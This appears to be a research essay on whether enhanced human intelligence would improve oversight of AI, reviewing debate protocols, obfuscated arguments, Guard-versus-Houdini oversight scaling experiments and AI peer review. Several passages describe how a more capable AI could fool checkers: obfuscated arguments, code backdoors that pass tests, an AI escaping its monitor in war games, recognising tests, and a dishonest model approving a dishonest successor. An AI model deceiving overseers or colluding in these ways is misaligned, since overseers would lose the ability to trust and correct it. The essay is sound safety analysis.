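Suppose an argument depends on all 10,000 of its subclaims, and one is false. A debater who can examine 100 of them and has no idea where to look will find the flaw 100 / 10,000 = 1% of the time. The other 99% of the time he finds 100 true subclaims, just as he would in a sound argument. So if he finds no flaw, a judge who initially gave the argument a 50% chance of being sound should raise her estimate only to 50.25%.

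Spot checks work much better on an argument whose conclusion can hold despite a few errors. Suppose the conclusion is wrong only if at least 500 of the 10,000 subclaims are false. Then, when it is wrong, 100 checks will find a false subclaim more than 99% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people may be able to trust debate only for arguments that are short enough to search or robust to a few errors. They believe that many important decisions depend on arguments that are neither.

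### A judge who can check larger steps

A more intelligent judge could perhaps take in more of an argument at once. Suppose an argument has a billion elementary steps and every claim splits into ten smaller claims. A judge who can check 100 steps at once needs seven levels of splitting, because a billion divided by ten seven times is 100, while one who can check 1,000 needs six.

A tenfold improvement in the judge makes little difference to the verdict, whether or not Bob can find the flaw. If he can, both the original judge and the improved one will reach it, the improved one a round sooner. If he has to guess, his chance of leading the judge to the flaw rises from one in ten million to one in a million.

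Checking several steps at once makes more difference when an argument is only slightly too long. If a judge has time for 100 checks on an argument of 10,000 steps, checking one step at a time covers 1% of it, and checking ten at a time covers 10%. A judge who checks 100 at a time covers all of it and needs no help from the debaters. But Alice can make her argument ten times as long by adding one more level of splitting, which takes only one more round of debate, so judges would have a hard time keeping up.

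A new concept can shorten an argument far more than a better memory can. Suppose two diagonally opposite corners are removed from a chessboard, and the question is whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. Someone who tries to settle this by placing dominoes has to rule out an enormous number of arrangements. But opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so the dominoes cannot cover the board.

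Barnes and Christiano make a similar point about experts, whose concepts let them give much more compact arguments than a layperson could follow. An enhanced judge might learn such concepts quickly, and the debaters could then use the compact argument. This is probably the best reason to hope that larger steps would help. However, experts often trust a concept because of long experience with it, which intelligence doesn't supply. If the debaters can't find the flaw, they may not have a compact argument to teach the judge either, and she would have to discover one herself.

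A smarter judge might also make fewer mistakes about individual steps, which would help honest debaters. In the honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano wrote out, the two sides' estimates for a final subclaim differed by at most about four percentage points, 100% against 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side, and they thought this was probably too much to ask. A judge who wrongly rejects one sound step in 100 will accept every step of a sound 100-step argument only 37% of the time, but this rises to 90% if she wrongly rejects only one in 1,000. The more accurate judge could accept longer honest arguments, but she would be no better at finding the one false step among 10,000.

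### Recognising a suspicious argument

If a judge can recognise that an argument is obfuscated, she does not need to find its flaw. Suppose she recognises 80% of obfuscated arguments and wrongly suspects 20% of sound ones. If half the arguments she reads are sound and half are obfuscated, 80% of those she does not suspect will be sound. This tells her far more than 100 spot checks could, and it would work even if neither debater could find the flaw.

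But it is unclear what she should look for. Barnes and Christiano considered two possible signs. One is that nobody would have come to believe the conclusion through such an argument, but an honest expert who reached the conclusion by intuition also has to construct a different argument for the judge. The other is that the argument is long and a single error would ruin it, but their honest arguments were like that too. They wrote out less than half of one and already had about 30 claims.

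In the comments on *Debate update*, one reader suggested that the honest debater could start a new debate about whether the argument is obfuscated. The reply was that the debater might be unable to justify this suspicion. Someone who has solved many physics problems may feel that one approach will get messy and another will be clean, but can't prove this to someone who hasn't solved them. A judge with the same experience might share the feeling. The judge would then be relying on domain expertise, though an enhanced judge might acquire it faster.

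The same reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws in these physics arguments, and was told that nobody had tested this systematically. It would also be worth testing judges of different ability. They could read a mix of honest and obfuscated arguments, with too little time to check every step, and say which ones they trust.

The judge wants to know whether the debaters would have found a flaw if there had been one. If a competent opponent searches a ten-line proof for errors and finds none, the proof is probably sound, but if he searches for a factor of RSA-2048 and finds none, the judge has learned almost nothing about whether one exists. A laboratory could plant errors in sound arguments similar to the one under debate and measure how often the debaters find them. If they found nearly all the planted errors, even a judge of ordinary ability would have some reason to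 trust an argument in which they found none.

A judge's ability to recognise suspicious arguments has two further limits. If a laboratory trains the debaters on her verdicts, a dishonest debater will learn to write arguments that she does not suspect. When she does suspect an argument, she knows only that she should not rely on it, and she may still have no idea whether its conclusion is true.

### Knowing the answer by another route

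A judge who can run a primality test does not need to examine Alice's ranges. Similarly, if an inventor describes a machine with 10,000 parts that supposedly gives out more energy than it takes in, a physicist knows from the conservation of energy that the description contains an error, and does not have to find it.

An enhanced judge would probably discover more of these shortcuts, which give her the right answer even when the debaters cannot find the flaw. But if she can settle the question herself, she does not need the debate. The more important cases are those where the debaters know the answer in a way she cannot follow, for example because they have seen a pattern in millions of examples. Her intelligence would then help only as far as it let her learn the pattern or find the answer another way.

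The debaters may also have no other way to tell that the conclusion is false. If neither suspects that it is, the judge would have to understand the subject better than both AI systems do. Nobody yet has a principle like the conservation of energy to check the claim that a larger, still untrained model will be honest.

### Writing out the whole argument

Researchers have also tried to change the rules of debate so that obfuscation no longer helps a debater win. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proposed that Alice write out her entire argument in steps that a person could check. Bob reads all of it and points to a wrong step, which the judge then checks.

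Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a legal contract drafted by an AI system. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions, so every passage matters, but paying an expert to read everything the system writes would be far too expensive. In a doubly-efficient debate, the judge reads only a few sentences, however long the contract is. They proved that, under certain assumptions, the honest debater can win using not much more computation than solving the problem takes, even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power.

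Alice can no longer rely on hard subclaims, because every step is now easy to check and Bob can go through them all. To show that RSA-2048 is prime this way, she would have to write out about 10^308 divisions, which she could never finish.

Some honest arguments are also too long to write out. An AI system may reach an answer in a few steps that a person could follow only if they were broken into an enormous number of smaller ones. A billion steps of 20 words each would fill about 200,000 books. A judge who can follow larger steps does help here. If each step can be ten times as large, Alice has to write only a tenth as many, so the debaters can handle arguments about ten times as long with the same effort.

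### Counting what the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) works out how little a judge has to read. Its measure is debate query complexity, the smallest number of bits (yes-or-no pieces of information) a judge must look at to decide a debate correctly.

Suppose the debate is about a calculation made up of s simple steps, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the result of every step, and Bob points to one that does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads which step he means, and then looks at its result and its two inputs. This takes at most

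log₂(s) + 3

bits. For a billion steps that is about 33, of which 30 identify the step and 3 are the values to check. If the answer depends on every bit of the input, the judge cannot manage with fewer than log₂(n) bits for an input of n bits, which is about 20 for an input of a million.

The judge's part of this is simple enough for a child to learn, so there would be no reason to enhance her. But the result assumes that both debaters have unlimited ability, so Bob always finds the wrong step. He cannot do that when an argument is obfuscated. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debaters with limited computing power as an open problem.

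### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, which first appeared in 2025, deals with obfuscation without making Alice write out everything. Bob no longer has to find the false subclaim. He only has to say how likely each one is to be true, and Alice has to show that his probabilities are wrong. The debate goes as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the correct answer is yes.
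2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
4. A calculation shows what these probabilities imply for the claim that Alice has just split. If the result differs from Bob's earlier figure, Alice gains points for having predicted the direction of the difference and loses points for having predicted the opposite.
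5. Alice picks a subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 for it. Later rounds are worth more points.
6. In the last round, the judge decides whether the remaining subclaim is true. Alice gains or loses points depending on how far off Bob's probability was and whether she predicted the direction.

Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each has a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low. If the judge checks it, she has a 90% chance of gaining 0.1 points and a 10% chance of losing 0.9, so on average she gains nothing.

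### What the stability condition rules out

A dishonest Bob can use the same method against an honest Alice. Suppose she splits a true claim into 100 true subclaims, all of which it depends on. Bob says that exactly one subclaim is false and gives each a 1% chance of being the false one. He has denied the claim completely, but Alice can only show that his probability for any particular subclaim is off by one percentage point.

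Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee that an honest Alice can win only if her argument is *stable*. Let ε be the largest error in the probability of any one subclaim. An argument is ρ-stable if such errors can make the overall answer wrong with a probability of at most

ρ × ε

For 100 subclaims that must all be true, ρ is 100, because errors of 1% are enough to overturn the claim with certainty.

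Many arguments from evidence are much more stable. Suppose Alice claims that most of 300 studies support a drug, and 200 of them do. About 50 of those 200 would have to be wrong to remove the majority. To deny her claim completely, Bob would have to give each of the 200 studies a 25% chance of being wrong (so ρ is only 4), and an honest Alice can show that 25% is much too high.

An honest Alice with an unstable argument may lose, even if both debaters know she is right. A dishonest Alice gains nothing by making her argument unstable, because the guarantee against false claims does not depend on stability. If the protocol works as intended, most of its mistakes should therefore be rejections of sound work.

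The guarantees hold on average over many questions, so the debate can still go wrong on a particular one. Bob may need much more computing power than Alice. The bound on his work contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round, and with ten subclaims this factor is about a billion. The proof shows only that a good strategy for Bob exists. Constructing it as the proof does would require knowing the true answers, so a laboratory would have to hope that training finds it. The 2025 version had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability wrongly, and the July 2026 version corrects this.

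### Whether better rules could avoid the limit

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes the newest protocol, which includes the stability condition in its rules. Bob first works out how sensitive Alice's argument is to errors in her subclaims. If it is too sensitive, she loses at once. This would happen if, for example, she claimed that 50 out of 99 studies support a drug, because a single mistake would reverse the majority. If her argument is stable enough, Bob draws a subclaim at random, with higher odds for those that matter more, and the debate continues with that one.

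If Alice claims that 200 of 300 studies support the drug and the majority in fact does not, at least 50 of the 200 must be wrong. Bob picks one of the 200 at random and has at least a one in four chance of catching her. In general, he catches a false claim with a probability of at least

1 / ρ^d

where d is the number of levels. With ρ = 4 and four levels, this is 1 in 256, so the laboratory has to repeat the debate many times. With ten subclaims at each level that must all be true, it falls to 1 in 10,000, the same as picking one of 10,000 steps at random. Unlike the guarantees for prover-estimator debate, this one holds for every question.

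Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better than spot checks if it can use human judgement only by asking for verdicts. If an argument has 10,000 steps that must all hold, 100 verdicts give a checker at most a one-percentage-point advantage in telling a sound argument from an unsound one. The proof treats Bob and the judge as a single checker who does not know in advance which steps are false.

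A smarter judge could do better than this only by settling more of the argument with each verdict, or by using knowledge that doesn't come from checking the argument's steps. A protocol could in principle also exploit how people reach their verdicts, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could adapt the known methods to do this, because it would essentially require reading the program behind human judgement.

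### What these protocols still ask of the judge

All these protocols assume that the judge is right about whatever finally reaches her. Someone also has to decide whether the subclaims, if true, would establish the claim. Suppose Alice says a model is honest if it passes most of 300 tests. She may be right about every test, but her conclusion does not follow if the model can recognise tests. Li and colleagues require that people can easily verify how the subclaims combine, which may be difficult for arguments about AI systems that nobody understands well. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* leaves open what to do about judges' systematic errors and about information that debaters might hide in their subclaims.

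Nobody knows how many arguments in alignment research are stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest, as an optimistic possibility, that all relevant claims are either mathematical, with proofs that a program such as Lean can check, or based on noisy evidence that does not depend much on any single result. A safety case could easily mix robust evidence with a few claims that must all be true. The written case that a larger model will be honest rested on five such claims, which gives a ρ of 5 at the top level. If each of the five rests on a two-thirds majority of experiments, with a ρ of 4, a single debate under Li and colleagues' rules would catch a false case at least one time in 20, and about 60 debates would catch it 95% of the time.

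That would be an excellent result, and it would require only 60 human judgements. But it depends on the judge recognising misleading experiments. If the model had recognised all the experiments as tests, she could be misled in every debate. A more intelligent judge might notice what the experiments had in common, even if she could not search a billion steps.

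## How much a few standard deviations count against a superhuman system

A more intelligent judge might notice what several misleading experiments have in common. But a more capable AI system might produce experiments whose common feature is harder to notice. Her chances of noticing it may depend on how far her ability falls below the system's, or only on her own ability.

In the *gap model*, a checker's success depends on the difference in ability between the checker and the system, as in chess. A player rated 1,500 usually beats one rated 1,200 and usually loses to one rated 1,800. If her opponents improve as fast as she does, she wins no more often than before.

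In the *threshold model*, the checker needs only enough ability to tell sound alignment work from unsound, no matter how capable the system is. For example, anyone who can multiply can confirm that 89 × 97 is 8,633, whether a child or a supercomputer found the factors.

Under the gap model, any gain in a checker's ability helps somewhat, but progress in AI gradually cancels it. Under the threshold model, a gain may achieve almost nothing if it falls short of the threshold, but one that reaches it remains useful however much AI improves.

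### Oversight as a contest

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed version of the gap model. It treats oversight as a game between two AI models, the Guard and the Houdini. The Guard tries to catch or stop the Houdini, which is usually more capable and tries to get past the Guard.

They rate the players with the Elo system, which chess players use. If the weaker side is behind by some number of points, its expected score is

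1 / (1 + 10^(gap / 400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half.

| Gap in points | Weaker side's expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 400 | 9% |
| 600 | 3% |
| 800 | 1% |

A checker who narrows the gap from 800 points to 400 becomes about nine times as likely to win, but she still loses ten games out of eleven. The same 400-point gain would raise her chance of winning from 50% to 91% against an opponent who had been her equal. In the gap model, enhancement therefore adds most to the chance of winning when the checker is nearly level with the system, and a checker who starts far behind will probably still lose.

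No conversion from IQ to Elo exists, so nobody can say how many Elo points one SD of IQ corresponds to. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* treats IQ and chess ratings as separate measures of performance and notes that there is no general measure for all possible minds. To find a conversion for oversight, researchers would need to test people with known IQs as the Guard against AI systems. The conversion would probably differ for every game, and between beginners and experienced players.

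### Three stages of getting better at a game

Engels and colleagues gave each AI model a general rating and a game rating. The general rating came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. The game rating came from the model's results in the game, with separate ratings for playing Guard and Houdini.

They expected the relation between the two ratings to have three stages. A player below some minimum ability can't play at all, like a toddler at chess. Above the minimum, the game rating rises in a straight line:

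game rating = lowest rating + slope × (general rating − minimum)

The line eventually flattens again, because nobody can play any better. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, however intelligent they are otherwise.

They tested this on a simple counting game. Two players take turns counting up by one to four numbers, and whoever says 21 wins. The first player can always win by stopping at 1, 6, 11 and 16. AI models wrote programs to play the game, and the programs' ratings showed all three stages. The weakest models wrote programs that played badly, the middle models wrote better programs as their general ability increased, and the best models all found the winning strategy.

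The last stage matters for the choice between the two models. When a task has a ceiling and a checker reaches it, a superhuman system has no advantage over her in that task.

### Four games

Engels and colleagues then tried four games that resemble oversight more closely.

In Mafia, five villagers (the Guards) try to identify one killer among them by talking and voting. In Debate, the Houdinis are the debaters and the Guard is the judge. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini changes a program so that it still passes its tests but gives a wrong result for one input the Houdini chooses, and the Guard reads the code and says whether it looks suspicious. In Wargames, the Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, the Guard plays its monitor, and a third model narrates and decides who won.

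From the slopes they fitted, they predicted how often oversight would succeed against a Houdini 400 points above the Guard in general rating:

| Game | Who gained more from general ability | Predicted success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Guard | 13.5% |
| Debate | Guard (the debaters hardly gained at all) | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Guard (the Houdini hardly gained at all) | 9.4% |

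These 400 points measure general ability, so it is a coincidence that some of the figures are close to the 9% that the Elo formula gives for a 400-point gap in a game. The result for Debate should be compared with 50%, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. The predictions allow the Guard to work through intermediate models where that helps. Success declines further as the gap grows. A summary of an earlier version, *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, put it at nearly zero beyond a gap of about 1,000 points, though the later figures for Debate level off at about 50%.

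The general ratings of the models in these experiments ran from 1,103 to 1,377, so no Guard faced a Houdini 300 points above it. The figures for a 400-point gap are extrapolated from the fitted lines. The Houdinis had also only been told to deceive, not trained to do it well, and many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person.

### How the two models fit together

The slopes are more informative than the success rates. Suppose the Guard's game rating rises by *a* points for each point of her general ability G, and the Houdini's by *b* points for each point of its general ability H. The Guard's lead in the game is then

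constant + a × G − b × H

If *a* and *b* are equal, only the difference between G and H matters, as in the gap model. If *b* is zero, only the Guard's ability matters, as in the threshold model. Which model applies depends on how much extra ability helps a system fool its checker, and this can differ from task to task.

In Debate, *b* was close to zero. A more able debater defending a falsehood usually faced an equally able one defending the truth, so their improvements cancelled out. This is encouraging for enhancement, because a better judge would then stay better however capable the debaters became. But it holds only while the honest debater can find the flaws in the other's arguments, which it can't do when those arguments are obfuscated.

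Backdoor Code had the most worrying slopes, because the Houdinis gained much more from general ability than the Guards did. However, the more capable Houdinis were better mainly at writing backdoors that worked. Their working backdoors were no more likely to deceive the Guard than those written by less capable models.

Other experiments with AI checkers have had mixed results. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) found that larger checking models caught more cheating, although the gains flattened out, and that more capable models were harder to check. This fits the gap model fairly well. In *The Oversight Gap* (2026), nine models fell well short of the best possible checking, but the shortfall had no detectable relation to their capability, and most of it disappeared when the models were told what to compare. If people are similar, a good instruction might sometimes help a checker more than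 several SDs would.

### Overseeing in several smaller steps

A Guard who would lose to a very capable Houdini in a direct contest may still be able to oversee it through a chain of models. She first oversees a model only slightly more capable than herself. If it passes, it becomes the Guard for the next model, and so on up to the most capable one. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight and worked out when it helps. Joshc's chain of simulated researchers had the same structure. Every step in the chain has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

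Suppose a task gives the Guard an 800-point lead over a Houdini of equal general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point to either side's game rating. If the Houdini is 800 points more capable than the Guard, the lead disappears and the Guard succeeds only half the time. If the same gap is covered in four steps, with each Guard facing a Houdini 200 points more capable, each Guard keeps a 600-point lead and succeeds 97% of the time. All four steps succeed 88% of the time.

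When the task favours neither side, splitting the capability gap into smaller steps lowers the chance of success. The Guard has a 9% chance against a Houdini 400 points more capable. With two steps of 200 points, each step has a 24% chance of success, and both succeed only 6% of the time. Engels and colleagues proved that a single step is best in this case if both sides gain equally from general ability. When the task very strongly favours the Guard, the best steps are about 174 points long.

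An enhanced human could be the first Guard in a chain. If she were capable enough to replace the first AI Guard in the four-step example, the chain would have three steps and would succeed 91% of the time instead of 88%. The improvement is small because the remaining steps, in which AI models oversee other AI models, are as risky as before.

The calculation may also be too optimistic about chains in general, because it treats the steps as independent. A dishonest model that gets past the first Guard could deliberately approve a dishonest successor. An error at the first step would then be the worst, which would be a reason to put the most able human checkers there.

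### How long an advantage lasts

Suppose a checker is useful until the gap between her and the system reaches some limit L. If the gap is now D and grows by r a year, she will be useful for (L − D) / r years. Enhancement that adds g to her ability once reduces the gap to D − g, so she will be useful for (L − D + g) / r years. The difference is

g / r

years. It doesn't depend on L, so we need not know what error rate is acceptable to see how much time enhancement buys.

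Chess is a rare case in which people and machines have long been rated on the same scale. According to AI Impacts, chess programs took roughly 40 years to rise from 1,300 points to 2,800, about the level of a world champion. At that rate of about 38 points a year, an extra 100 points kept a player ahead of the machines for about 2.7 more years. The best programs are now hundreds of points above any human player.

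No such common scale exists for judging research, but r is evidently large. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its scale is arbitrary, set by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 points and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150. Since September 2024, the best available model's score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for the older type of model that does not reason at length before answering. Another Epoch AI analysis dates the acceleration to April 2024 and gives similar rates, about 8 points a year before and 15 after.

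These figures use data up to 1 September 2026, and developers have since released stronger models. In November, PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at the top of a different index.

Nobody knows what g would be on this scale, or whether it makes sense to place a person on it. But for a single enhancement to gain ten years at the present rate, g would have to be 140 points. That is almost four times the 36-point difference between GPT-4, released in March 2023, and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026.

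This may exaggerate the problem. The index measures what systems can do, and their ability to mislead a checker may grow more slowly, as it did in Debate. Progress may also slow. Still, a one-time gain from enhancement is poorly suited to closing a gap that grows every year.

The formula assumes that the enhanced checker can start work now. If she was enhanced before birth and needs 20 years to grow up and learn the field, ordinary checkers may have stopped being useful long before she is ready. Part of the time that enhancement adds will then have passed before she starts work, and if g / r is short enough, she will never be useful. An adult treatment would avoid most of this delay.

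Even if the gap between the checker and the system stays the same, the risk of failure accumulates. Engels and colleagues point out that if a laboratory takes the same risk repeatedly, and each failure is permanent, the chance of having avoided failure shrinks exponentially. That chance falls below one half after about seven decisions with a 10% risk each, or about 14 with a 5% risk. An enhancement that halved the risk would be valuable because it would roughly double the number of decisions before that point, but it would not solve the problem.

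### Targets for enhancement

Advocates of enhancement mostly think in terms of a threshold. Yudkowsky and Soares hope for people one or two steps beyond Einstein or von Neumann. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, they explain that these people would only have to be able to work out how to build an aligned and stable superintelligence, not become anything like one themselves. The threshold depends on how hard that problem is, not on how capable AI systems are at the time.

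Their plan also requires many enhanced researchers, years or decades of work, and a halt to AI development, because even people well beyond Einstein probably could not solve the problem fast enough during a race. In the formula, the halt sets r to zero, so any advantage lasts indefinitely, which is why their plan can succeed even if the gap model is right.

But we can't convert one or two "steps" beyond Einstein into standard deviations, because a step has no defined size and Einstein, as far as anyone knows, never took an IQ test.

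In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen proposes creating many people seven standard deviations (SDs) above the average. He thinks navigating the creation of advanced AI will probably require solving philosophical problems that today's population cannot solve in the few decades available. On a normal curve, that population includes a handful of people at six SDs, so the target has to be higher. He expects about one person in 10^12 to reach seven SDs, so probably no one ever has. He does not aim higher because every large change to how humans come into being carries risks, and he sees no need to add to them.

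This shows at most that six SDs have not been enough so far, not that seven would be. The few people who may be at six SDs are mostly not working on alignment, and many of them may never have had the education for it, so perhaps a thousand researchers at five SDs would be enough. Or the problem may be too hard even for people at nine. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic ceiling for an adult treatment is a gain of two or three SDs, so only someone already at four or five could reach seven that way.

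In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (HIA stands for human intelligence amplification), he gives a further reason for wanting more intelligence. If the first failure is fatal, people have to rely on theory and foresight, and he thinks intelligence helps more with these than with trial and error. He sees no clear limit beyond which better thinking would stop helping. He concedes that very smart people can talk themselves into false beliefs, but he thinks they do so less readily about dangers that seem concrete and near, and that more dangers seem so to someone with a better understanding.

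These are reasons to expect more ability to help, but they are little evidence of whether there is a threshold. If anything, a benefit without a clear limit would suggest that there isn't one.

### Whether a threshold can hold against any system

The threshold model clearly holds for Lean, the program that checks formal proofs. Lean has no general intelligence and is far less capable than the system whose proofs it checks. In November 2026, thezvi's newsletter *AI #196* reported that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, and that Anthropic had since used Claude to shorten the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If a step were wrong, Lean would reject it no matter who had written it.

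A person who reads a safety case in ordinary language is less like the proof checker Lean, because she has blind spots. If a system searches for them, she is competing with it, and her ability relative to the system's falls as it improves.

A system that is honestly trying to do good research does not search for the checker's blind spots, and she can protect herself further by rejecting every argument she cannot follow completely. A more capable system might then produce a larger number of sound arguments that she can follow, so its greater ability would help her. She would lose any sound work that is too difficult for her to follow, but the threshold model could hold for the rest. Whether a few SDs are enough then depends partly on the system's intentions and on how the laboratory trains it.

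Yudkowsky and Soares's plan halts AI development, so they do not have to claim that enhanced people could safely judge an AI system's work however capable the system is. Anyone who wants to use the same people as checkers while development continues has to make that claim and explain why the gap in ability between the people and the system would not matter.

### Whether the human range is narrow or wide

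In the gap model, how much a few extra SDs matter depends on how large the differences between people are compared with the differences between people and AI systems. If human ability spans a narrow range, AI systems will cross it quickly, and a few more SDs will hardly delay them. If the range is wide, the same few SDs may be a substantial distance.

Yudkowsky argued in an essay on the website Read the Sequences that human intelligence spans a narrow band. Einstein and the village idiot would be almost in the same place on a scale of all possible minds, although people tend to imagine the village idiot somewhere in the middle of a scale from a mouse to Einstein. A chimpanzee could not tell the two men apart. They have the same brain parts, with at most minor genetic differences, while a chimpanzee's brain has a different design.

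AI Impacts replies that the history of AI is evidence against a narrow range of human ability. If the range were narrow, machines should have crossed it almost at once in every field. Chess programs took decades to get from mediocre to world-class play, draughts programs took about 40 years to get from respectable amateur play to the level of the best players, and Go programs took about 25 years to cover most of the human range. People also differ greatly in what they achieve. In one Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored nothing and somebody scored 100.

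Similar brains can still perform very differently. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, compares them to a yard full of rocket cars that share a design, some of which barely move because a fuel tank is broken. Repairing a tank takes an afternoon, whereas designing the first rocket car took centuries. Less able people may likewise share Einstein's design but have more harmful mutations, so we can infer little about the gap in their performance from how similar their brains are.

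If Grace is right about mutations, removing the many slightly harmful variants that everyone carries might make people considerably more intelligent than anyone now alive. But once those variants are gone, the basic design of the human brain could limit further gains, and nobody knows where that limit would be.

Human ability seems to vary widely even in tasks that brains evolved to do, and not just in games like chess, which might exaggerate the differences between people because they are unnatural for human brains. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) uses the example of driving, which mostly requires recognising objects and moving among them. At the time, self-driving cars seemed to have been stuck for a while between the worst and the best human drivers, which suggests that the gap between those drivers is wide.

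Yudkowsky compares the designs of brains and AI Impacts compares performance, so they are partly measuring different things. A checker's errors are a matter of performance, which makes AI Impacts' comparison more relevant here. It also gives better reasons to think that the human range is wide.

It helps the case for enhancement less than it seems to, though. A chess champion plays better than a beginner mainly because of years of study, and AI Impacts itself says it is unclear how much of the variation in performance comes from general ability. The range of human skill could be very wide even if biology can change only a small part of it.

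The evidence also concerns levels of ability below the best humans. A superhuman system would be above them, and AI Impacts explicitly leaves open how far ability extends there. Even a wide human range could be small compared with the distance to such a system. AI may also be improving faster now. Chess programs took decades to cross the range of human skill, but OpenAI's agents doubled within seven months their success on research tasks of two to four hours.

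### IQ beyond the range where anyone has measured it

The idea of a gap assumes that people and AI systems can be placed on one scale, which *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* disputes. If intelligence has no single order from less to more, a curve of AI progress that passes the human level at some date makes no sense. A system might write proofs that no mathematician could find and still respond to six failed tests with conclusions that any careful reader would reject. A checker could then be far behind the system in one respect and ahead in another. The gap that matters would be the one in the particular kind of checking, which Engels and colleagues tried to measure with separate ratings for each game.

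A similar doubt applies to IQ as the scale for people. Benson-Tilsen calls it a very imperfect proxy for problem-solving ability but good enough for choosing genetic variants. That may be true for modest gains. Nobody has been tested at seven SDs, so we don't know whether people at that level would be exceptional at judging research or mainly at the kinds of puzzles in IQ tests.

Even if the relation between IQ and skill at finding flaws in research stayed the same, much of the gain in IQ would not carry over to that skill. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 and the relation stays linear. People seven SDs above average in IQ would then be 3.5 SDs above average in the skill, a level that about one person in 4,300 reaches. Nearly two million people alive today would be at least that good.

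The best of many enhanced people would do better than this average. The line might bend upwards if some insights are possible only above a certain level of intelligence, but it might equally well flatten. If the correlation is close to 0.5, though, a laboratory that could directly measure skill at checking might find people as good as the average enhanced checker without enhancing anyone.

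## What ability adds when AI help, time, panels and formal proof are available

A laboratory could also give its unenhanced checkers better help. AI critics could search each paper for flaws, more people could read it and spend longer on it, and a computer could verify any proofs. Laboratories can already do most of this, but nobody can hire an enhanced checker yet. The case for enhancement therefore depends on what a more intelligent checker would add to this help.

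### What AI critics find and what they miss

Researchers test AI reviewers much as the BMJ tested human ones, by planting errors in papers. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers and gave the papers to twelve AI reviewers. The errors ranged from slightly misquoted numbers to abstracts that contradicted the paper. The best reviewer in astrophysics found 71% of the errors, and the best in machine learning found 81%. The BMJ's reviewers found under a third of the major errors in the first paper they reviewed, though the papers and errors were of a different kind.

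One AI agent found 29% of the astrophysics errors when the researchers only asked it for a referee's report. When they gave it detailed instructions, it wrote programs to check the paper's numbers and found 61%.

For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. Running the same model again found nothing new, so the improvement came from using different models. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. For example, Litvak had deleted one paper's statement that it reported every measure and every excluded participant, and no system flagged the possibility that something had gone unreported. A checklist might fix this weakness, as it did for Chauvin and colleagues' beginners, but only for omissions that somebody has thought to list.

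The best system cost about 30 cents a paper and the most expensive about $50. Paying someone to read the output costs much more. The eleven systems in Litvak's comparison wrote 3,641 comments on the ten papers. Many were presumably duplicates, and some may have identified real faults in the original papers, but Litvak did not measure how many were wrong. Zubeldia and colleagues did measure this, on papers without planted errors, and found that fewer than 10% of most systems' criticisms were clearly false. Among criticisms of the mathematics, however, 30% were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

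The planted errors in both studies were ones that a reader could point to in the text or notice as a gap in it. Zubeldia and colleagues chose not to include inadequate experiments, missing controls or questions of interpretation among the planted errors, but these are the most likely weaknesses in a written argument that a larger model will be honest.

### How long it takes to judge a criticism

For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists judged 2,960 criticisms of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from three AI models. The scientists judged 908 of them twice and spent 469 hours in total, or about seven minutes per judgement.

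The scientists considered 92% of the criticisms from each paper's best human reviewer correct, compared with 82% to 86% for the AI models. But the AI models' correct criticisms tended to be more important, and no human reviewer had made about a quarter of the points the models raised. When two scientists judged the same criticism, they agreed 86% of the time on whether it was correct, but only 60% of the time on how important it was. Someone still has to decide which criticisms matter, and even experts in the field often disagree about that.

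### Dividing the work between people and an AI

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested a way of letting people decide only where they are likely to help. The task was to judge whether each of 1,918 sentences was factually accurate. The sentences were written by Gemini models from Google DeepMind, where most of the researchers then worked. An AI rater researched each sentence online 50 times, and its confidence was the share of attempts that gave the most common verdict. If this was above 62%, the AI's verdict stood. Otherwise, people recruited online decided by majority vote.

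| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority of several people | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
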